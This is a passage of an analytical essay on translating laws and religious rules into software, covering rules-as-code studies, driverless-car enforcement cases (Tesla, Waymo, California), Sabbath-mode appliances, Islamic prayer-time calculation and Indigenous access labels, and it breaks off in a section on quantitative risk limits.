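Tidying meant making capital letters and tenses uniform, dropping words such as "the", and repairing rules that would not run. It raised the overlap in terms from 4% to 40% in the first week, so much of the apparent disagreement was about naming. The meeting probably helped too, but its effect can't be separated out because the coders had different sections and more practice in the second week. With only three coders, the results are weak evidence about coders in general.

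The measure also compares the text of rules, so it can treat two rules with the same meaning as different. For example, "if A or B, then C" is logically equivalent to the pair "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but the text differs. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the coders understood the law differently, and a high score would be weak evidence that they understood it correctly.

Some of the differences are important. The section on research or study lists five matters to which regard "shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair, such as its effect on the market for the work. Two coders wrote this as an obligation to consider those matters. The third wrote a rule that if somebody is deciding whether a use is fair, then regard *is* had to them. A program using the third coder's rule would infer that every official who made a decision had considered the market, so it could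 never report that one had not.

The way coders write an exception can also affect what happens when a fact is missing. The Act gives copyright owners a rental right over certain works "other than a computer program". One coder made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another gave the right generally, added an exception for computer programs, and ranked the exception higher. Witt and colleagues consider both versions technically sound. But in this logic a rule applies only once all its conditions are established. If the system has no information on whether a work is a computer program, the first version gives no right and the second gives one, a difference the coders seem to have introduced without anyone asking them to choose a default.

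The coders also disagreed about how finely to divide the text. One treated "research or study" as a single term, while another split it into eight, separating research from study and lecturing from teaching. An Australian court had considered research and study separately in a 1990 case, so the finer version was closer to the law. The researchers had told the coders to code the statute alone, so they could not have known this from their task. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend that coders also read each section in the context of the whole Act, consider its purpose, look at court decisions and then test the code.

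Whether a newspaper gave "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work depends on the facts of each case. The coders marked such terms with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. Australian courts cannot settle the meaning beforehand, because they may rule only on actual disputes.

### Adding a lawyer to the team

Comparing the advice that programs give is a better test than comparing their source code. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, gave fifteen teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and asked each to build a tool that would tell members of the public how the extract applied to them. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

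Most of the tools, including those from the mixed teams, gave incorrect legal advice. They also tended to make the law stricter than it is, and the participants did not notice the errors. Escher and colleagues, who analysed more than 100 hours of recordings, blame a difference in how the two professions reason. Computer scientists learn to work within a fixed set of rules, while lawyers learn to weigh considerations outside the text, and the teams had no good way to combine the two approaches.

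This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks involving a lawyer is enough, though less so for long projects. The participants were students in a study, while the programmers who translated French family benefits into Catala worked closely enough with the text to find a bug in the official software. The tendency towards harshness is more worrying than the errors themselves. Random mistakes would sometimes favour the applicant, but mistakes that mostly make the law stricter would take money or protection from people entitled to it, as Robodebt did.

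Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, describe a shift in rules-as-code research from literal translation towards methods that treat coding as interpretation. This makes formal translation more like legal alignment, since both then need competent readers. They differ mainly in whether the rules are read once, before deployment, or each time a case arises.

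### Laws that assume leniency

Drivers know that police officers ignore many small violations, but even a careful reader would not learn this from a traffic statute. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that legislatures wrote many laws expecting lenient officials and patchy enforcement. Enforcing those laws perfectly would therefore make them stricter than legislatures intended.

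They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action, and propose that when a government automates one of these, it should preserve or increase human involvement in the others. For example, if a camera detects cars that run a red light, an officer might decide which drivers deserve a ticket. Red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds, so some leniency is already automated.

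The proposal concerns machines that police people. With a driverless car, the machine is the one being policed, so its designers have to decide whether it should take advantage of the leniency that human drivers enjoy.

### A rolling stop in software

Many American drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping, and Tesla gave a test version of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving Beta, a setting that did the same. In January 2022, Tesla filed a recall report over the setting, covering 53,822 cars, with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

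According to the report, the car could make a rolling stop only if the driver had enabled the setting, every road into the junction had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less, and the car was approaching at less than 5.6 mph. Visibility also had to be good, with no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature. After meetings with NHTSA, it agreed to disable the feature through a software update, on the ground that failing to stop might increase the risk of a crash.

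Tesla had in effect translated a custom into a quite precise formal rule with exceptions. Its engineers could code either the custom or the letter of the law, so the dispute was over which one the car should follow, not whether rules can be coded. Other disagreements between letter and practice may be of the same kind.

NHTSA had reason to object even though nobody had been hurt, because a limited period without injuries is weak evidence about rare crashes. The reasons for tolerating a human driver's rolling stop also apply poorly to a machine. An officer who lets one pass is forgiving one driver on one occasion, perhaps because people get tired or misjudge their speed, whereas Tesla had chosen in advance to break the rule and could repeat the breach in tens of thousands of cars.

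It is also unclear whether anyone other than drivers accepted the rolling stop. Drivers seldom object to each other's rolling stops, but a blind pedestrian who listens for cars to stop before crossing may object strongly, and is unlikely to be able to tell the driver. A system that learned from drivers' objections to each other would miss this. Here the regulator classed the rolling stop as unacceptable, acting as what Hadfield and Weingast call a classification institution.

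### The stopped school bus

American states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and few people think it is acceptable to bend this rule. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after one of its cars drove around a school bus in Atlanta that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. In a letter that NHTSA published, the district wrote that five of the violations happened in November, after Waymo had told it about software updates meant to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were arriving and leaving. In December, Waymo filed a software recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

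Law and practice agree that drivers should stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, so this case doesn't support either side of the argument over rolling stops. The problem looks like a failure to follow the rule rather than to specify it. The core of the rule is about as clear as traffic law gets, yet a company with strong reasons to follow it needed more than one attempt. Programmers can write the rule in one line, but the car still has to detect the arm, determine whether the rule applies to its lane, and wait until the bus has finished loading or unloading.

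The Austin reports also show the value of an outside observer. The buses carried cameras, so the district could compare the footage with what Waymo said it had fixed. A passenger in one car would have seen a single incident and could not have known it was part of a pattern.

### Citing a car with no driver

Traffic enforcement usually begins with an officer handing a ticket to the driver, which isn't possible when a car has no driver. California changed its procedure on 1 July 2026 so that an officer who sees an alleged traffic violation may issue a notice to the car's manufacturer, according to the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles.

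The officer can tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, and then either leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative at the scene. The manufacturer must send the notice to the department within 72 hours of receiving it. An officer who reasonably believed that the driving put others at risk can mark the notice for priority review, which cuts the deadline to 24 hours. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may have its permit restricted, suspended or revoked.

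The department then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix. If the manufacturer cannot fix it, the department may act against its operating permit, according to a statement reported by The Washington Times (2026). Focusing on the manufacturer seems sensible because the same software drives the whole fleet. Correcting that software can prevent a violation from recurring in any of the cars, while a fine for one incident might not change anything.

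Driverless cars do not get tickets in the usual sense. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of driverless cars, says that a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company and that keeping score might be enough to motivate it. He thinks the consequences are what matter. A company could treat a small fine as the price of breaking the rule, whereas losing its permit would be closer to a prohibition. That threat works only if the department is willing to carry it out against a large operator.

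Officers may issue a notice but do not have to, so they can still ignore a trivial breach. The rules therefore leave it partly to the police whether to enforce the law as written or follow usual practice. Officers may be less lenient with a driverless car, since nobody in it can explain that she is on her way to hospital.

California also gave emergency officials a more direct way to control the cars. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and that local emergency officials may send electronic "geofencing" directives, which mark an area that cars must temporarily stay out of. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, a company's fleet then has two minutes to leave or avoid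 the area, and the company may lose its permit or have it limited if its cars violate the restriction.

A directive like this avoids much of the interpretation that troubled the coders. It comes in a form the car can use, from an official with authority to send it, and it covers cars already inside the area. At 25 miles per hour, a car travels more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, enough to leave most emergency scenes unless traffic has stopped. A town could send the hours of the Well Street closure in the same format. Someone would still have to decide whether the dialysis patient's bus may enter, and in California the congregation could not send the directive itself.

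### The posted limit or the flow of traffic

Suppose the limit on a motorway is 55 mph and most cars do 63. A driverless car doing 55 obeys the law but may not be the safest car on the road. If there are 20 cars per mile in its direction, about $8\times 20=160$ of them overtake it every hour, and each has to notice it and go round. If it did 63, hardly any would need to overtake it. Crash studies going back to the 1960s found that crash rates were lowest among drivers close to the average speed and higher among both slower and faster drivers.

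People who think driverless cars should match the flow of traffic also argue that other people can predict a car that drives as they do. They see the posted limit as only part of the rule, because legislators, police and drivers all expect some tolerance. The speed-limit experiment partly supports this view, because the students who coded the letter of the law produced a system that almost nobody wanted.

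Defenders of the posted limit can answer that faster crashes do more damage. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car at 63 has about 31% more of it than the same car at 55. The old studies were also of human drivers, and some of the slow ones may have been lost, unwell or about to turn, which would raise their crash rate for reasons other than speed. A driverless car that keeps to 55 may have none of these problems.

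Another argument for the posted limit is that manufacturers should not be the ones to change it. A manufacturer that decides 63 is acceptable has rewritten a public rule for its whole fleet, without the notice and comment that Citron wanted even from a government agency. Also, as driverless cars become common, they make up more of the traffic whose speed they copy, so a fleet that matches the flow may help keep it at 63, while a fleet at 55 might gradually slow everyone down.

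The best case for departing from the letter of the law is probably a blocked lane rather than speeding. If a lorry breaks down beside a solid line that cars may not cross, a driverless car that never crosses the line will hold up everyone behind it. Traffic codes often make an exception for obstructions, and where they do not, the car's rulebook can rank obeying the line below keeping the road clear. A manufacturer can publish such an exception and ask the regulator to approve it. This keeps the benefit of local practice without letting the company choose in private which laws to bend, but approval may take months, which is too late for a car already stuck behind a lorry.

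A trial could shift opinion on whether driverless cars should keep to the speed limit or match the traffic around them. With a regulator's permission, an operator could randomly assign cars to keep to the limit or to exceed it by up to 5 miles per hour when traffic does, on the same roads and at the same hours. If the cars that kept to the limit were involved in clearly more injuries per mile, defenders of the posted limit would have to accept that obeying it was causing injuries, and should press for the limit to be changed. If there was no difference, or the faster cars injured more people, the main safety argument for matching traffic would fail. The trial should count injuries as well as crashes, since several minor rear-end collisions may matter less than one pedestrian struck at speed. It would also need a great many miles of driving, because serious injuries are rare.

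Researchers could test the claim about practice more easily with California's notices. They could watch a set of junctions, record rolling stops by human drivers and driverless cars, and compare how often officers respond to each. If officers let both pass, that would support the view that the rule applied in practice is more lenient than the written one. If officers regularly cite driverless cars for rolling stops they forgive in people, they are already enforcing the written rule against machines, and a car that learned from sanctions would have to stop completely.

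## Who can say that a machine keeps a religious rule?

Anyone with a camera can record whether a driverless car stopped at a stop sign, but it is much less clear what to record to find out whether a family may use a particular oven on the Jewish Sabbath.

One view treats a religious rule like any other specification. If the rule is that touching a control must not start the heat, an engineer can write that down, build an oven to match and check it with a meter, and the engineer's own beliefs don't matter. On the opposing view, the rule means whatever an authority the believers accept has ruled it means, so an oven that no such authority has approved has no religious standing, whatever its circuits do. Formal translation needs something like the first view, while Hadfield and Weingast's classification institutions fit the second. The Sabbath is a good test case because rabbis and engineers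 have worked on it together for decades and argued in print about the details.

### Fire, building or a weekday act

The Sabbath lasts about 25 hours, from shortly before sunset on Friday until after nightfall on Saturday. Jewish law forbids 39 kinds of work on it, including sowing, baking and kindling a fire. Festivals have similar rules but allow cooking food for that day, as long as nobody lights a new flame. Some prohibitions come from the Torah and others from later rabbis, who allow exceptions to their own rules much more readily.

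Orthodox authorities agree that people should not switch on electrical devices during the Sabbath, but not on the reason. Peninei Halakha's *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, a chapter of Rabbi Eliezer Melamed's guide to Jewish law, begins with the easy case of devices containing metal that glows, such as a heating element or an old-fashioned bulb. Medieval law already treated heating metal as a form of kindling. The authorities disagree about the reason for devices with no glowing part, such as a fan or a telephone.

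| Authority | Switching on a device with no glowing part | Adding to a current that already flows |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham Isaac Kook | Torah prohibition, because electricity has the power of fire | Torah prohibition |
| The Chazon Ish (Avraham Karelitz) | Torah prohibition, because closing a circuit builds an implement | No Torah prohibition |
| Isaac Schmelkes | Rabbinic prohibition, because it creates something new | Creates nothing new |

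Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, whose opinion many later authorities follow, doubted even the third reason. In a passage reproduced in a collection on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish sources, he finds no prohibition in simply connecting a telephone to the current. He would still allow it only in great need, because most people could not see how a telephone differs from a lamp and might conclude that lights were allowed too.

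The last column of the table matters to engineers. One design for a Sabbath mobility scooter keeps a weak current running all the time, so that the rider's switch only increases it. A user who follows the Chazon Ish can accept this reasoning, but for a follower of Kook, using the switch still breaks a Torah law. Engineers cannot settle this disagreement by measuring the current.

### Doing and causing

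Much Sabbath technology relies on *grama*, or indirect causation. The Torah forbids "doing" work, and the Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic debate, infers that causing work indirectly is different. In the standard example, someone sets barrels of water in the path of a fire. The heat bursts the barrels and the water puts the fire out.

According to a chapter on grama and ovens, also on Sefaria, an influential sixteenth-century ruling allows a person to do this on purpose only to avoid a great loss. Without that limit, people could get all their ordinary work done indirectly and have no real Sabbath left.

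The most useful precedent for machines is the Talmud's discussion of a man who ties up another in the desert at night, so that the next day's sun kills him. The Talmud classes this as indirect killing, because the sun was not up when he tied the knots. The Chazon Ish applied the same reasoning to milking cows, which suffer if nobody milks them. A farmer may attach the pipes while the machine is off and let a timer start the current later.

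The Zomet Institute, an Israeli centre that brings rabbis and engineers together, has built many devices on this principle. Its "grama phone" sends a pulse about every ten seconds to check the receiver, and connects the line if someone has lifted it. Lifting the receiver does not itself close a circuit. The Israeli army bought hundreds of these phones for calls that are essential but not a matter of life and death.

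Joseph Soloveitchik, a leading American authority, rejected the comparison because the sun was absent when the man tied the knots, whereas the electricity is already present when the farmer attaches the pipes. In the chapter's reply, the timer corresponds to the sun, and the electricity corresponds to the natural forces that move the sun. Both sides describe the wiring the same way but disagree about which part to compare with the sun.

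### Inside an oven's Sabbath mode

In 1997 the appliance maker Whirlpool asked STAR-K, an American kosher certification agency, to help adapt its ovens, according to STAR-K's *Sabbath Mode and Sabbath Compliant Appliances*. Whirlpool patented the result the next year under the name "Sabbath Mode". The main changes are listed below, with details from STAR-K's *All About Sabbath Mode Appliances and Warming Drawers* and from Samsung.

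| Function | Ordinary use | Sabbath mode |
|---|---|---|
| Door switch | Turns the light on and off | Disabled, so the light does not change |
| Display and sounds | Respond to each touch | Stay fixed and silent |
| Safety cut-off | Turns the oven off after 12 hours | Bypassed |
| New temperature setting | Takes effect at once | Takes effect after a delay |
| Thermostat | Active | Still active |

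Suppose a cook raises the temperature setting on an oven during a festival. The display does not change, and the heating element carries on as before. The oven checks its settings at random moments, and at the next check, 15 to 25 seconds after she pressed the keys, it reads the higher setting and turns up the heat. That check would have happened even if she had not touched the keys. The delay does nothing for the food, so the rule it serves is "silly" in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' sense. The word means that the rule has no direct material benefit and is not a judgement on the faith behind it.

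Despite the name "Sabbath mode", STAR-K forbids changing the temperature on the Sabbath itself, as opposed to a festival. The ban applies even with the delay, because the thermostat still works and a new setting will affect when the flame goes on or off.

STAR-K also certifies a second group of ovens, which it calls "Sabbath Compliant", that have no delay. Some have a light that shows when the element is drawing power, so the cook can time her adjustments herself instead of relying on a software delay. During a festival, she may raise the temperature while the light is on and lower it while the light is off. Raising the setting while the element is already heating prolongs the heating but does not start it.

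Refrigerators need other changes. In STAR-K's certified mode, the compressor starts only after a delay when someone opens the door, and defrosting runs on a timer. Many ordinary refrigerators time defrosting by the number of door openings, so each opening makes the heating elements turn on sooner.

Somebody also has to start the appliance's Sabbath mode on time, usually by setting the mode or a timer by hand on Friday. A device that GE Appliances launched in 2021 instead has the calendar programmed until 2050. Israel Hayom's *Could GE kosher kitchen appliances make cooking on Shabbat possible?* reports that it switches the oven into Sabbath mode 90 minutes before sunset on Friday and back 90 minutes after sunset on Saturday. The mode lasts about 27 hours instead of the usual 25. Communities disagree about when night falls, and some wait 72 minutes after sunset, so the extra time lets one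 setting serve most of them.

### The 2008 ruling against the buttons

Moshe Heinemann, STAR-K's senior rabbi, allowed people to press the delayed buttons on festivals. In June 2008 leading authorities in Israel and North America forbade it. They included Yosef Shalom Elyashiv and Shmuel Wosner in Israel, and Yisroel Belsky and Mordechai Willig in the United States.

In the Sefaria chapter's reconstruction, Heinemann's case begins with a sixteenth-century ruling that a person may, on a festival, put a candle where the wind will later blow it out. The ruling allows this even when no great loss is at stake, although the same author had required such a loss for putting out a fire on the Sabbath. A later commentator suggested that "perhaps" the rules about grama are more lenient on festivals in general. Heinemann treats this suggestion as the law, and it follows that a delayed button is permitted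 on any festival.

His opponents think a "perhaps" is too weak a basis for the ruling. Moshe Sternbuch was especially worried about its consequences, because engineers can now fit a delay to almost any device. If grama needs no special reason on a festival, people could chat on a grama phone all day, which nobody in the dispute would accept. The Zomet Institute itself does not approve its grama devices for inessential use on festivals. Followers of Soloveitchik do not consider a delayed electrical switch to be grama at all. The chapter concludes that Heinemann is highly respected but that people should not rely on this ruling.

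In guidance issued in response, STAR-K (2008) blamed part of the confusion on the name "Sabbath mode", which the manufacturers had chosen. Its current guidance, updated in 2023, still allows the buttons on festivals.

The dispute was not about how the ovens work, so better testing would not have changed anyone's mind, and no delay a manufacturer chose would have satisfied everybody. This is strong evidence that a technical description is not enough to settle whether a machine keeps a religious rule.

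Melamed proposes a test that an engineer could use. He holds that a device that seems to work as it does on weekdays is not grama, however it is wired, and that only an obvious and lengthy delay can make it so. He accepts, for example, a key that arms a burglar alarm ten minutes after someone turns it. A designer could build the same delay into an oven. But Melamed allows grama only in cases of need, and an oven can't detect whether a cook needs the food to be hotter or only wants it to be.

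### A passenger's weight

A Sabbath lift runs all day without anyone pressing a button. It stops at every floor or every second floor, opens its doors for a set time and moves on. A passenger only has to step in, but doing so adds weight, and the motor responds to it. Melamed describes three positions.

- **Do not use it.** Riding a lift is a weekday activity, and the passenger makes the motor draw more power.
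- **Ride up but not down.** On the way down, the passenger's weight helps to generate electricity, so the passenger takes part in producing it. Levi Yitzchak Halperin, who headed an institute for science and Jewish law, held this view.
- **Use it freely.** The lift would have made the trip anyway, and the passenger has no interest in how the motor copes with the load. Auerbach was among those who took this position.

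Melamed prefers the third view and praises those who keep to a stricter one. Changing the software could not satisfy the strictest group, because a heavier car takes more energy to raise. The lenient ruling depends on the passenger's interest, which is not part of the lift.

A person's interest in the light also decides cases involving motion sensors. On Melamed's account, a person may walk down a street where a security light will come on, because she only wants to get past and has no use for the light. She may not walk up to her own front door if a light there will come on to help her find the lock. She also may not enter a hotel room that lights itself, since the hotel installed the system partly for her convenience. A coded rule that "no movement may switch on a lamp" would wrongly forbid the first case. But because movement turns on a light in all three cases, a rule that permitted the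 first on the basis of sensor data alone would also permit the other two.

### A hallway light in Bournemouth

In September 2008 the company that managed Embassy Court, a block of 36 flats in Bournemouth, England, put motion-sensing lights in the hallway and landings to save electricity. Gordon and Dena Coleman, an Orthodox couple from London, had a weekend flat there. Their front door opened into the range of a sensor, so they could not leave on the Sabbath without turning on a light.

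The couple offered to pay for an override switch and any extra electricity. According to The Jewish Chronicle, the company's chairman answered that this would "set an unacceptable precedent". The Yeshiva World's *England* adds the company's reason, that it could not defend an exception to the other leaseholders. The couple taped over the sensors and received a letter telling them not to interfere with the lights. In March 2009 they sued for religious discrimination and breach of their lease.

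In *Martin Creed is not kosher* (Nearly Legal, 2009), the housing solicitor Giles Peaker doubted that the couple would win, and in particular could not see how the Human Rights Act applied, but he sympathised with them. The leaseholders owned the company jointly and nearly all of them wanted the sensors, and he thought that well-meant majority rule in such companies can make life very hard for one household. By June the residents' annual meeting had voted to allow the switch, and the couple's solicitors expected this to end the case.

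Nobody at Embassy Court had tried to encode a religious rule. The lights were meant to come on when somebody moved in the hallway and otherwise save power, and they did exactly that. They still imposed a heavy burden on one couple, because nobody had asked the residents how a sensor would affect them. The procedure that Townsend and colleagues designed for the curtain-opening robot, in which users look for ways a rule could harm them, would probably have caught this in an afternoon. The remedy was also cheap, since a 20-watt lamp left on for 25 hours uses half a kilowatt-hour.

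The company might have hired a rabbi to argue that the couple were mistaken. Nachum Rabinovitch, whose opinion is in the Sefaria collection on electricity, held that there must be a limit to how far an automatic system's acts count as a person's own. He saw no ground for a prohibition if someone does not touch the system or do anything special to start it, even if that person benefits. This seems to allow walking down a hallway. Binyamin Zimmerman of the Zomet Institute, in the same collection, is much stricter about Amazon's Alexa. The device analyses all nearby speech for its name, so ordinary conversation sets off a function that its owner wants during the week. He considers that a serious problem even if nobody says "Alexa" all day.

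But winning that argument would not have helped the Colemans, who would still have stayed indoors. A building manager has to decide only whether the residents sincerely follow the rabbi they cite and what it would cost to accommodate them, not which rabbi is right.

### Twenty automated homes

Woodruff, Augustin and Foucault (2007), in *Sabbath Day Home Automation*, studied people who had chosen their own automation. They visited 20 Jewish homes, mostly Orthodox, around New York and San Francisco, and interviewed 29 people in visits lasting 90 minutes to two hours. Nine homes used simple timers, and six used X10, a system that sends commands through a house's wiring. The other five had an expensive system that was programmed with the Jewish calendar for decades ahead. In one eleven-bedroom house, it sent about 5,500 signals to 175 devices over a three-day holiday.

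Many rabbis accept timers, which a person sets before the Sabbath to take effect during it, but reject motion sensors, because the person's body triggers them on the Sabbath itself.

The most surprising finding is that these families valued having no control over the system, because they did not have to think about a light they could not override. When the system made a mistake, the ideal response was to accept it calmly. One woman called the fixed schedule a good lesson in living with what you have. Designers of smart homes usually assume that people want more control. A designer who measured success by how easily residents could correct the system would have seen a voice command as an improvement, but it would have spoiled the day for these families.

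The researchers also asked whether this automation was a way of cheating. One participant answered that the sun did not stop when God rested on the seventh day, and that a timer likewise follows rules someone set beforehand. Woodruff and colleagues point out that long before electricity, Jews used elaborate arrangements for forbidden tasks, such as employing non-Jewish servants. For these families, the automation had become a custom. One man who had used the same timers for over thirty years did not want new features because he wanted to keep the day as he had known it.

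The sample leaves out people who reject such devices, the researchers recruited some participants through a company that sells the devices, and nobody on the research team was Orthodox. The study is therefore good evidence of what satisfied users value, but it says very little about whether the devices meet religious law. It also shows that authority can rest with a particular person. Clients of the expensive system would phone its developer to keep a light on for another half hour, although they could have changed the setting themselves, and some thought of the system as an extension of him.

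### A car that nobody drives

An Orthodox Jew may not drive on the Sabbath, but whether she may ride in a self-driving car is a newer question. In The Forward's *Are self-driving cars kosher?*, Joel Landau, an Orthodox rabbi in San Francisco, begins by comparing the car to a lift. A car booked and programmed before sunset might be allowed, unless it responds to the passenger's weight or she has to do something to start the ride. He thinks engineers could meet these conditions, but he is not sure they should.

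Amanda Russell is a rabbi in the less strict Conservative movement, which has allowed driving to synagogue on the Sabbath since 1950. She suggests that a self-driving car booked and paid for in advance might be better than driving oneself. The Forward's *You Can’t Drive On Shabbat. But Can A Self-Driving Car Drive You?* quotes a column by Yehoshua Looks, who treats the 1950 decision as a warning because many people went on to use their cars for shopping. In the same article, Ysoscher Katz, who teaches Talmud, fears that self-driving cars would make the Sabbath feel like any other day, which he calls a potential "tragic loss".

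Several Israeli rabbis would forbid self-driving cars outright, and a defender of the technology answers them one by one on Sefaria. Yisrael Rosen, the engineer and rabbi who founded the Zomet Institute, expected that control-centre staff would have to work through the Sabbath to supervise the cars. The defender calls this an unchecked assumption and predicts that computers will do the supervising. So far Rosen looks closer to the truth, because California's new rules require operators to answer emergency services within 30 seconds, which presumably takes staff on every shift.

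Shlomo Aviner accepts that the law, read narrowly, seems to allow a car programmed in advance. He forbids it anyway, following Moshe Feinstein, who feared that timers would let factories run on the Sabbath as usual. The defender replies that most authorities permit timers, and that rabbis may not add new decrees so long after the Talmud. Yuval Cherlow objects to the effect a street full of cars would have on the Sabbath, but would consider exceptions for disabled people and essential police work. The defender argues that these exceptions show Cherlow knows the mechanism is permissible.

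This last reply seems too quick. Cherlow relies on the medieval commentator Nachmanides, who pointed out that someone could avoid all 39 kinds of work and still spend the day weighing fruit, loading donkeys and keeping a shop open. He therefore held that the Torah also commands rest itself. Yaakov Ariel, another Israeli authority, applies this to electricity. He suggests that even if using one appliance breaks only a rabbinic rule, using a great many might break a Torah law.

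If Ariel is right, a certificate for one appliance cannot show that the rule has been kept, because the rule concerns the whole day. A house could contain 175 devices, each with valid approval, and its owner could still be spending the Sabbath like any other day. An engineer might limit the number of devices, but no authority has set a limit, and it is hard to imagine one doing so. The spirit of the day also changes with habit. As the defender points out, rabbis once forbade running on the Sabbath and later allowed it for people who ran for pleasure.

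### The angle of dawn

Muslims pray five times a day at hours that depend on the sun. The dawn prayer begins at first light and the night prayer when twilight ends, and anyone fasting for Ramadan must stop eating at dawn. Timetables and phone apps define first light as an angle, the number of degrees the sun is below the horizon. Religious and scientific bodies have adopted different angles, and most apps let the user choose which body's angle to use.

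If the angle is $\alpha$ and the latitude is $\phi$, then at the equinox the time from first light until the sun's centre reaches the horizon is

$$4\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\sin\alpha}{\cos\phi}\right)\ \text{minutes},$$

with the arcsine in degrees. People see the sun about four minutes earlier than that, because air bends its light and the upper edge appears first. At 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Madrid and Philadelphia, three common settings give these times at the equinox.

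| Setting | Dawn angle | Dawn prayer begins | Night angle | Night prayer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic Society of North America | 15° | 75 min before sunrise | 15° | 75 min after sunset |
| Muslim World League | 18° | 91 min before sunrise | 17° | 85 min after sunset |
| Egyptian General Authority of Survey | 19.5° | 99 min before sunrise | 17.5° | 88 min after sunset |

Someone who finishes breakfast 80 minutes before sunrise has kept the fast under the first setting but finished 11 minutes too late under the second.

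The afternoon prayer has its own menu, which offers a choice between schools of Islamic law. Most schools start the prayer when an object's shadow has grown by the object's own height since noon. Under the Hanafi school's usual rule, it starts when the shadow has grown by twice that height. On the same day at the same latitude, the Hanafi start time is 52 minutes later.

Further north, the sun may never reach the required angle. In London it never sinks 18 degrees below the horizon between late May and late July, so a program that used only the 18-degree rule could not calculate a time for dawn. Apps therefore offer a second menu of substitute rules, such as using a fixed fraction of the night.

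Unlike the disagreement over ovens, these are partly about facts. Observers can record when they first see light in the desert, and better observations might persuade a body to change its angle. But a believer who is fasting can't wait for those observations to decide when to stop eating. The menu lets the software be exact without its programmers ruling on Islamic law, but it also lets a user who wants to eat longer move the calculated dawn by 24 minutes. Users could always look for a convenient ruling, and the software only makes this quicker.

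### Stories for the winter

Many Indigenous communities restrict who may hear a song or see an image, and when. In some Native American communities, people tell certain stories only in winter. Museums and libraries hold recordings of such material, often made a century ago by visiting researchers who did not note the restrictions.

Traditional Knowledge Labels, from an organisation called Local Contexts, let a community attach its own rules to these records. A seasonal label marks material meant for a particular time of year, and others mark material meant only for women or only for men. Each label has a standard symbol, but the community writes the accompanying text. An outside engineer therefore does not have to work out the rule, and the label names the community as the authority for it.

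The labels inform people but do not block access, so a visitor can read one and still play the recording. Mukurtu, an archive program that began as a project with the Warumungu people of central Australia, can show an item only to users whose profiles match the community's conditions. This is regimentation, in the sense introduced earlier, and it has the usual drawback that an elder cannot make an exception on the spot unless someone builds in a way to do so.

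Developers still have to decide how software should apply a label. A student in Sydney may request a winter story from Maine in July, when it is winter in Sydney and summer in Maine. The restriction most sensibly refers to the community's own season, but a program that used the date and the user's location would wrongly allow the request. A gender restriction is harder to apply, because the program must either ask the user's gender or guess it, and a wrong guess could offend both the user and the community. If a company copies the recordings into a language model's training data without their labels, the model cannot apply them.

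### Whose ruling, and who else is in the building

In each of these cases, engineers can establish how a mechanism behaves, but believers rely on someone else to decide which behaviour matters. A good label therefore identifies the authority behind the setting. "Sabbath mode: on" is a poor label, since STAR-K has to warn buyers not to assume that two ovens with that mode work alike. "Temperature changes on festivals, following Rabbi Heinemann" would let a follower of Rabbi Willig see that the feature is not for him. For Well Street, the minibus's record could include which elder had ruled on driverless vehicles and when, or note that nobody had yet.

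The authority also needs to know how the machine works. A rabbi who does not know that a refrigerator counts door openings cannot rule on it properly, so certifiers examine particular models, and GE's device went through laboratory tests under a rabbi's supervision.

Naming an authority works well when each person controls their own device, and it can work on shared devices if the setting only adds an option. Two families who share a kitchen can use the same Sabbath-mode oven, because the stricter family does not press the buttons. People who follow a stricter rule can avoid a lift that stops at every floor by taking the stairs, but this does not help someone in a wheelchair on the ninth floor.

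Giving each community its own rule stops working when the system acts on everyone within reach. A hallway sensor detects the Colemans whether or not they consent. A mosque's loudspeaker can announce dawn only once, so a congregation that follows two timetables has to pick one. Sometimes a cautious choice satisfies everyone. A household that disagrees about dawn can stop eating at the earliest time and pray after the latest, with a 24-minute wait in between. At Embassy Court, leaving the light on all Sabbath would also have worked, using half a kilowatt-hour per lamp. But if one resident's rule requires the light on and another's requires it off, no setting satisfies both, and the residents have to decide who gives way.

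## Can acceptable risk be set as a number, and by whom?

Risk varies by degree, unlike a hallway light, which must be either on or off, so people who disagree about a risk might seem able to compromise on a number. The council set such a number when it limited the minibus's chance of injuring a pedestrian to one in ten million per trip. Engineers like these limits because software can work with them. Critics reply that people object to risks for reasons a probability can't capture, and that the person who picks the number is rarely the one who gets hurt.

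Even people who want a number first have to decide what it should measure.

### Three limits and two policies

A town is choosing software for a fleet of driverless minibuses. Under policy A, the software makes ordinary driving errors, and each year there is a 1 in 100 chance that an error kills somebody. Under policy B, the software drives almost perfectly, but all the buses install the same updates. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a faulty update kills 100 people before anyone can stop the buses.

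Let $L$ be the number of deaths in a year. An *expected-harm limit* caps the average:

$$E[L]\le h.$$

A *chance constraint* caps the probability that the harm reaches some size $k$:

$$P(L\ge k)\le\delta.$$

A limit on *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) caps the average loss within the worst fraction $\beta$ of years:

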